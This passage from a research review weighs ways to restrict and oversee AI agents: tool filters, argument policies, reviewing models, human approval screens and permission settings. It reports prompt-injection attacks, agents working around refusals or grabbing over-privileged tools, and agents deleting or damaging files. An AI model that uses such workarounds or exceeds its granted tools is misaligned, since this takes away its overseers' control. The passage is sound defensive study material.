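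The denylist raised utility because it stopped attacks, so it would bring no such gain on a day without them. Of the 29 extra checks that passed, 15 came from reports that the attack would otherwise have spoiled by getting the agent to include the signing key.

The utility scores also don't measure the extra computation that came with the restrictions. The harnesses fed the model 79 million tokens (small pieces of text) with the allowlist on, against 35 million with it off, and most of the increase came from Claude Code. Network isolation raised the token count by about 40%. A likely reason is that agents kept looking for another way to proceed after a refusal.

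The same reasoning applies to the invoice agent. Cutting `run_code` off from the network should barely affect the agent's work, because its calculations don't need a connection. Removing `send_email` would disrupt the work more, because the agent uses it to query faulty invoices. `pay_supplier` is the hardest to restrict, because paying suppliers is both the agent's job and the main danger, so the company has to keep the tool and limit its arguments.

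### Variation between harnesses, and other limits

Results varied widely between harnesses. With path limits on, attack success was 46.9% overall, but it fell to zero in Codex CLI and gptme and stayed at 90% or more in Claude Code and Qwen Code. The attacks in those tasks used helper programs to write or delete files outside the permitted folders, and some harnesses may check only their own file-editing tools. With the command allowlist on, attack success was 18.3% in Qwen Code and 95% in gptme. A deployer therefore can't assume that a setting works in one harness because a setting with the same name works in another.

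When a setting marked the project's files as untrusted, Gemini CLI did not start in any of its 40 trials, so its attack success and utility were both zero. The other four harnesses with this setting kept working, with utility at 100%, and their attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

GLM-5.2 was the agent in every trial, and a model that resists attacks better, or works around refusals more persistently, could produce quite different figures. The researchers also wrote the attacks themselves and ran the same ones with each restriction on and off. A real attacker who met a restriction would try something else, so the trials probably overstate how well the restrictions work. Most rows in the table are based on only two tasks, and repeating a task ten times shows how much the agent's behavior varies on that task but gives little evidence about other tasks. Every trial contained an attack,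 so the study did not measure how much a restriction hinders ordinary use.

### Choosing the tools for each task

The restrictions in those trials stayed fixed for the whole session. A deployer can instead give the agent only what its current task needs. Surapani and colleagues list several things to limit, including which tools the agent can see, what arguments it may pass, how much data it gets back and how much authority it may hand to a helper agent. They want researchers to measure false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

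The simplest version changes only which tools the agent can see. The AgentDojo benchmark includes a tool filter of this kind. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's task and picks the tools the task requires, and the harness removes the rest. Because this happens before the agent reads any email, a hostile email can't influence the choice.

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, recomputed the filter's results from AgentDojo's published logs in November, using 76 of the 97 tasks. The filter cut attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%. It had no measurable effect on task completion without attacks, where the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, a difference of two tasks. A classifier that searched tool results for injections cut attack success to 7.9% but also cut task completion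 to 42.1%.

The agent in those logs was an early version of GPT-4o, dated May 2024. When Shavit ran a small live test with the newer GPT-5.2 and no defence, none of 20 attacks succeeded, although the model read the hostile text every time. Twenty runs with one well-known style of attack are too few to rule out a success rate of one in ten, and the attacker did not adapt. Still, the 6.5% comes from an agent much more susceptible to attack than the ones deployers use now.

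Shavit also built a stricter version and measured how often each layer of checking interfered with legitimate work. A model turns the user's task into a plan before the agent reads anything else, and ordinary code then checks each tool call against the plan. The code can check whether the tool is in the plan, whether the arguments fit and whether the steps come in the right order. In the table below, a task is blocked if the code refused at least one legitimate call. The last column adds tasks in which the code only flagged a call for review.

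| What the code checks | Attack success | Attack-free tasks blocked | Blocked or flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Tools and arguments, except for reads of the user's own data | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |

Most of the protection comes from limiting the agent to the tools listed in its plan. The plans contained about four tools on average, out of 11 to 28 available, and roughly 15% of the legitimate tasks needed a tool the plan had left out. Also checking the order of steps doesn't seem worthwhile, since it stopped only a few more attacks and nearly doubled the number of legitimate tasks blocked.

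The last row is the most useful for a deployer. Exempting tools that only read the user's own mail, files or calendar almost halved the number of blocked tasks without letting more attacks through. Surapani and colleagues would require authorisation for reads as well as writes, but here the damage nearly always came at a later step that wrote or sent something, and the code still checked that step. The exemption has to be limited to the user's own data. In the strictest version, also exempting the tool that fetches web pages raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%, because an agent can put private data in the address it requests.

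All of Shavit's own figures come from replaying old logs. The replay assumes that an agent gives up on an attack once the code stops a call, so the checks may look safer than they are. It also counts a task as blocked even if a live agent would have found another legitimate way to finish it, which makes the checks appear to prevent more tasks than they would in live use.

### Progent and the limits on arguments

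A tool filter either removes a tool or leaves it fully usable. If the user asks the agent to email Alice, the filter has to keep the email tool, and an attacker can use it to write to anyone. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with rules that also cover a tool's arguments, such as allowing an email only if the recipient is Alice. The harness refuses any call that no rule allows.

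The rules also change as the agent works, as the paper's main example shows:

1. A user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that name.
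4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes adding the tool for sending email.

A solver, which is software that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new policies at every step. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

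Step 3 meets this condition. Steps 2 and 4 do not, so someone or something has to approve them. The solver can prove that a policy has widened, but it can't distinguish Alice's honest request from the attacker's.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), where the attacker's own tools sit among the legitimate ones, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules for ASB reduced attack success to zero.

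To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues ran these tests with every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically approved. The figures therefore measure how well the policy-writing model resists injection, and the solver's guarantee contributed nothing. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates on that benchmark needed approval, which seems manageable if the reviewer stays attentive.

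*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write, and that hostile text in a tool's results may cause an update that loosens those policies. The solver addresses the second problem only if somebody refuses bad updates. Progent also does not stop attacks that change what the agent tells its user without triggering a forbidden tool call.

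Argument limits still helped agents that were already fairly resistant to attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%. This suggests that restrictions stop fewer attacks when the model is more resistant, but can still stop most of those that get past it.

### The same defences with a different model

*APEX* (2026) tests a new defence and reruns older ones, including the tool filter and Progent, with a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the new defence turns the user's request into a contract that states which actions the user has authorised and where each argument may come from. The harness checks every action with outside effects against the contract and plants decoy values in what the agent reads. If a decoy turns up in an action, the agent has drawn on information that it had no reason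 to use for the task.

| Defence on AgentDojo | Agent's model | Attack success, without → with | Attack-free tasks completed, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool filter, from Shavit | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% |
| Tool filter, from *APEX* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.0% → 0.2% | 88.7% → 21.6% |
| Progent, from Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
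| Progent, from *APEX* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.0% → 0.6% | 88.7% → 87.6% |
| The new defence, from *APEX* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.0% → 0% | 88.7% → 86.6% |

The tool filter did no measurable harm to one agent but cut the number of tasks the other completed from 86 of 97 to 21. The filter relies on a model to pick the tools, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably picked too few, though the caution about rivals' tests of CaMeL also applies here. Either way, a deployer can't assume the favourable result will hold without testing the filter with the model that will choose the tools.

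In the rerun, Progent did well on AgentDojo but badly on ASB, where it cut the share of attack-free tasks completed from 88.2% to 52.9% and left attack success at 14.3%. The rerun counted every request for human approval as a denial, whereas Shi and colleagues had approved them all. Much of Progent's usefulness may therefore depend on having someone available to approve requests.

The new defence also reduced attack success on ASB to zero, and the agent completed 90.2% of attack-free tasks. The researchers then removed the defence's parts one at a time. Without the contract check, attack success on ASB returned to 57.6%, almost the undefended level, while removing the decoys made no difference there. A third part handles refusals by either repairing the rejected action or restarting the agent without the hostile text. Without it, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 85.1% to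 62.2%. Some of the task failures under a restriction therefore happen because the agent recovers poorly after the harness blocks an action, and a better harness can reduce them.

The contract also has gaps. If the user authorises a reply to an email and the attacker influences only the reply's wording, the contract permits the reply. The contract cannot fully express a task such as carrying out whatever an email says, which was also a problem for CaMeL.

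Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) got weaker results in *SkillGuard*, which applies permissions to skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. Each skill must declare the permissions it needs, much as a phone app does, and the harness checks its actions against the declaration. Attack success fell from 35.3% to 20.7% when the hostile instruction suited the context and from 36.7% to 18.0% when it was obviously harmful. Agents with two of the three harnesses still completed about as many tasks, and agents with the third completed slightly fewer. Pan and colleagues concluded that some high-risk permissions need finer limits. For example, a skill with general permission to write files can still write the wrong ones.

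### Agents that reach for a stronger tool than they need

All the experiments so far involve an attacker. With a reckless agent, the question is instead whether it will use a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. If agents reliably chose the weaker tool, a deployer could leave the powerful ones in place for emergencies.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent an ordinary task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are narrow, and the other three carry more authority than the task needs, for instance because they bypass an approval process or expose unrelated data. The narrow tools sometimes return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark records whether it uses a powerful tool before trying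 all the narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models chose powerful tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two.

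Ordinary safety training did not stop agents from overusing powerful tools. Yang and colleagues successfully trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. One model's rate of overuse then fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5% of scenarios, while the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling agents to prefer the least powerful tool helped, but less so after errors had piled up. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, but Qwen3-8B still overused powerful tools in 27.0% of scenarios, and most deployers can't retrain their model.

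However, a deployer can edit the tool descriptions. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and labeled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The normal personnel tool is labeled "write, cost 3/10", and a tool that edits the employee database directly is labeled "administer, cost 8/10".

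The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools on nearly every model, by up to 19.3 points. Labels in the same format that gave response times did not help, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege. But most of the improvement came from agents using powerful tools later, not from avoiding them. With labels alone, several models tried all three narrow tools, got an error from each and then used a powerful one. ToolPrivBench's main measure does not count this as a failure, although each narrow tool would have worked on a second attempt.

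Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege had a larger effect. On the large model Qwen3.5-397B, the share of scenarios completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, the biggest gain in the study. The same model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Five of the eight models safely completed less than a third of scenarios even with the best combination of labels and instructions. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are an easy addition to enforcement but cannot replace it.

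There seems to be a strong case for removing unneeded tools instead of asking the agent for restraint. Neither study tested removal, but an agent cannot use a tool that the harness refuses to run, and the tasks in these scenarios did not require the powerful tools. Removal might still leave more tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but in its default setting it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios, mostly because it tried each narrow tool once and then stopped to report the errors. The least-privilege instruction, which includes advice to retry, raised that to 32.0%. A deployer who removes powerful tools should therefore also tell the agent to retry after a temporary error. Deciding which tools are unneeded is harder outside a benchmark, because nobody has checked in advance that the narrow ones suffice.

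These results also make it more plausible that a reckless agent will respond to a refusal by trying another tool. The agent receives a refusal from the harness as another failed call, and failed calls led most of these agents to turn to more powerful tools. The studies used temporary errors, so agents may react differently to a clear message that something is forbidden. But if the company caps `pay_supplier` and leaves `run_code` unrestricted, an agent with a large invoice to pay might pay it through `run_code`, even if no attacker asked it to.

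## Experiments on human approval of agent actions

The invoice agent has to keep `pay_supplier`, but the company can put an approval gate in front of it, where a person can apply knowledge that no fixed rule contains. A rule can check that a payment is under the cap and goes to a listed supplier, but only someone at the company would know that the goods never arrived. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that many permission decisions depend on what the user wanted, which users seldom spell out in advance. Approval gates are also among the most common safeguards. Wang and colleagues found them in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined.

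For an approval gate to work, the approver has to read the request, understand what the action will do, and be able to refuse before it takes effect, for example before an email is sent. An approver may read every word and still not understand the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a project's setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

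### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the largest experiment on whether people read permission prompts. The experiment used Anthropic's own coding agent, and the company has a stake in the result. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran even if they did.

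Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous commands. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewing model's rate stayed flat.

This decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between testers. Those who click through prompts quickly would tend to see more of them, so they may be overrepresented among the testers who got the dangerous command late. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to insert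 it.

The model blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. It allowed 116 commands, of which testers blocked 6, so having testers check everything the model allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. A human check on top of a reviewing model seems to add very little unless the person is more attentive or knowledgeable than these testers were.

There are good reasons to doubt that the gap between people and the model is as large as reported. Anthropic sells the product that contains the reviewer, and it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Anthropic also defined what the reviewer treats as dangerous, which may have helped the reviewer if the company chose the test commands. The testers were not working on their own systems, so they lost nothing by approving, and people paid to complete a task have a reason to hurry. Anthropic does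 not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused.

Even so, if developers protecting their own machines tripled the 13.6% rate, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

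In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of résumés, with help from an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong, and in some scenarios technical experts did worse than other participants. The result is similar to Anthropic's, but the figures are not directly comparable because these participants were using the agent's work rather than approving its actions. Still, the experiment suggests that expertise alone won't make human approval reliable. Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often raised people's trust in the agent, and they recommend warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to check.

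### Tests of the reviewing model

If people approve nearly everything, a deployer may prefer to have a model review actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder run without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which makes a quick first judgment and reconsiders at length only the actions it flags.

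The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also withholds the text that tools return, because injected instructions arrive there. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to proceed. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

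An earlier version of this reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. Such mistakes matter most when the known flaw is recklessness, because a reckless agent's actions are usually connected to what the user asked for.

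Two outside organisations have tested the reviewer. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, ran a pilot with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response. According to Anthropic, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms the pilot and says that Anthropic adopted its recommendations, but gives no miss rates.

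Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, recorded no successful prompt injections in 720 attempts against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without a reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about reviewing. In that test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% succeeded in the mode with an automatic reviewer.

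Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's account, got past auto mode about 80% of the time. The 720 failed attempts came from a fixed set of attacks, so they don't rule out his result.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. But people in Anthropic's own study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if someone who knows a production system and stops to consider one important change reads more carefully than a tester who has already clicked through dozens of prompts. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

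### Judging the effect instead of the command

Human approvers and reviewing models can both miss harmful actions when they see only the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed around this problem. In each of 102 coding tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool containing code that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a harmless version that differs only in the code inside the tool. The request and command are the same in both versions, so an approver who sees only the command cannot tell them apart.

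The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and holds back the result. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, then sends a short report to a model that approves or refuses the command. If the model refuses, Caper restores the container to its state before the command. In Claude Code, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with the built-in reviewer and in 6.9% with Caper in its place. Both reviewers used the same OpenAI model, so the 62.7% does not measure the built-in reviewer as Anthropic ships it.

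The report mattered mainly because it prevented false alarms:

| What the approving model sees | Dangerous tasks harmed | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A strict approver can prevent much harm by refusing any request that looks doubtful, but it also refuses most harmless requests. Given a report of an action's observed effects, the approver can be less strict when nothing bad has happened. These reports did not help every approver equally. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker approving model, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

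They also compared Caper with a system that lets the command run, then shows the agent a summary of the changes and leaves it to undo them. With that system, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. On another benchmark, where some of the harm came from leaked credentials, it did no better than having no approval, since undoing a change to a file does not reverse a leak.

For the invoice agent, trying an action first would work for `run_code`, because the company can run a program in isolation and see what it does. Calls to `pay_supplier` and `send_email` take effect outside the company's machines and can't be tried first, so the harness has to predict their effects from the call's arguments and the company's records.

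### What the approval screen shows

Caper's approver is a model, and people may not use the same information as well as a model does. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested human approvers in November, using scenarios close to the invoice agent's work (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). In one, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains an injected instruction, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To see the problem, the approver has to know what the file contains and what the user ruled out.

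The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Everyone judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe.

| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
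| The arguments, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, reorganised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

On the last screen, the reviewer can read a sentence above the buttons saying that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can also open the supporting log entries. The screen does not label the action as a violation, so the reviewer still has to check the action against the user's limits.

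Unsafe approvals were less than half as common with the fullest screen as with the plainest. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The evidence that reorganising the information helped is weaker. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two screens.

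People also refused more legitimate requests with the fuller screens, 14.2% with the last screen against 8.3% with the first. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. If those rates held, the last screen would cause about 59 extra wrongful refusals per thousand legitimate requests and double the time each decision takes. If only one request in a thousand were an attack, the last screen would not be worth using for small payments, but it might be for very large ones.

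These rates probably would not hold where unsafe requests are rare. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, and participants had reason to stay alert through a session of about 20 minutes. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. A comparison with Anthropic's testers is consistent with this. They met one dangerous prompt among many and refused it 13.6% of the time, while participants with the plainest screen refused 45% of unsafe requests. The tasks and the people differed too much to attribute the whole gap to how often danger appeared.

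A summary also has to be accurate. If a hijacked agent wrote it, the attacker would in effect control what the reviewer reads. Hossain and colleagues therefore draft the summary from a separate record of tool calls that the agent cannot change. In their experiment with people, they assumed that every summary was correct. In a separate test, the software behind the approval screen detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The reviewer would never see a violation that the software missed.

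The same software can refuse an action without asking anyone. This cut the share of attack runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the number of legitimate runs completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. None of the screens produced as large a reduction, though the two tests used different cases. If the harness can establish that an action breaks a rule, there is little reason to ask a person whether to allow it.

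### Why rules that say "ask" gave little protection

Users who tire of approval prompts might do better to decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea in August with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions during a day of email, travel and errands. The user's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 overreached, for instance by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

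One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a reviewing model had not already allowed, which included all seven overreaches. The third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was 25.0 points in the original sample, so the additions don't explain it. The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewing model, although that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

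The participants who wrote rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision until a prompt appeared. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. This difference explains nearly all of the gap in how much overreach the two groups blocked. If the rule-writers had approved at the other group's rate, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, compared with the other group's 60%.

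Yan's experiment does not show why the people who wrote rules approved more. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel that the system has already screened whatever reaches them. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, while the other group saw 18, so they were not worn out by prompts, but seeing fewer did not make them more careful either. They also felt as much in control as the other groups did, so a deployer can't rely on users' confidence as a sign that a gate is working.

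Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, and a participant may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The experiment involved no real money or data. But participants approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, which is harder to explain by personal preference.

The few "never" rules that participants set blocked 31 overreaching actions without needing anyone's attention, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. None of the required actions touched private information, so a "never" rule for that category would not have blocked any of them, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Participants could not know in advance which actions their tasks would require. A deployer whose agent does one recurring job usually does know, and can use "never"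 more freely.

### Which gates the evidence favours

These experiments give a deployer the clearest guidance on what to show an approver. Both people and models made better decisions when they could see what an action would do, and Caper's results suggest that this description should come from observing the action's effects where possible. The evidence from people is thinner, coming from one short study in which attacks were common.

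The evidence for requesting approval less often is more mixed. Anthropic's testers did worse as the number of prompts increased, so fifty prompts in a session waste most of the approver's attention. But the same testers missed most dangerous commands near the start, and Yan's rule-writers saw fewer prompts and approved more. Reducing the number of prompts probably helps only if something else makes the remaining ones stand out.

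The placement of approval checkpoints may affect how well they work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes during long tasks. They used a mathematical model to place checkpoints, balancing the time each check takes against the work an unnoticed error would spoil. Participants finished 13.54% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. The study involved no attacker and measured how quickly people repair errors, so it doesn't show whether they would refuse a dangerous action.

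None of these studies compared requiring approval only for irreversible actions with requiring it for every action. The argument for limiting approval to irreversible actions is inferred from how little attention approvers have. If an approver will look closely at only a few requests a day, those should be the ones where a mistake is permanent. The deployer can handle the others with backups or fixed limits, or by removing a tool. Usage data offers some indirect support, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

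None of the experiments tested the kind of approval a careful company would want, which is rare, high-value and given by trained staff who answer for the result. The closest evidence comes from two surveys of people who use coding agents at work, and their findings conflict. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 76.6% of practitioners said that they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than other requests. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that, for six of seven types of action, developers on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and neither covered formal sign-off procedures.

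For the invoice agent, the company could send a named person in accounts only the payments that fail the harness's checks against the ledger and the purchase order. The screen should show the supplier, the age of the bank account on file and the difference from the order, all taken from the company's records rather than written by the agent. The company can measure whether that person would catch a bad payment by occasionally inserting fake requests that move no money, as the vendor did with Anthropic's testers, and counting how many get approved.

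## How permissions are set and approved in everyday use

In the approval experiments, researchers decided which requests people saw. In everyday use, people also control the settings and can tell an agent to stop asking for approval. Most of the available records come from coding agents, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent that handles invoices.

### What Claude Code users approve

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published data on Claude Code in August 2026. Users approved 97% of individual permission prompts but only 61% of the agent's plans.

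An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. But the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands too, so carelessness probably explains part of the rate. The rate also covers only the requests that still reach a person, and many users have changed their settings so that fewer do:

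- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. An allow-rule tells the harness to run any matching command without asking.
- 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The first two figures are for people and the third is for sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of the bypassing. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the sessions with bypassed prompts ran in an isolated container, where skipping the prompts can be reasonable.

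Many of the allow-rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, for the same reason that `run_code` is hard to restrict. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with an allow-rule, so the share of active users with a nearly unlimited rule could be as low as 24% or as high as 48%.

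UpGuard (2026), a security company, examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Each file lists the permissions for one project. Of these files, 22.2% let the agent delete anything with the `rm` command, 21.3% let it exchange data with any web address through `curl`, and 14.5% let it run any Python program. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. Developers normally keep these files out of public projects, so the people who published them may be less careful than most.

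Users can end up with such rules without intending to. UpGuard explains that when someone keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to add a rule so that it can stop prompting for approval. The rule has to be broad enough to cover the next, slightly different command, so a user who has approved a few particular downloads may end up allowing downloads from anywhere.

### Two comparisons that favour auto mode

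Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, in which a model reviews actions, using real sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

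This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode was still optional, and the people who turned it on may have had different projects or more experience. A bigger problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the two modes had equally many sessions, and each had 63 with serious harm, all flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions under manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. The comparison could also make auto mode look less safe than it is, for instance if people gave it longer and riskier jobs.

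Using a model as the grader adds some doubt. If the grader and auto mode's reviewer tend to overlook the same harms, the reviewer will let those harms through and the grader won't count them.

Anthropic's productivity figure has a similar weakness. Among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Fewer interruptions plausibly help, but people with a lot of code to deliver also have more reason to turn interruptions off, so high output may lead people to auto mode. Pull requests also vary in size and quality. Anthropic could answer both questions by assigning the mode at random.

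For some companies, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no permission checks, rather than manual approval. Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Since mid-May, the reviewer has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Some of those blocks may have been false alarms, but bypass mode would not have checked any of the actions.

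### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Users filed 205 of them as GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. There was confirmed harm in 158 cases, and the other reports described a working attack or a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

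| What contributed | Reports, out of 290 |
| --- | --- |
| The model took a wrong action | 130 |
| The model did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
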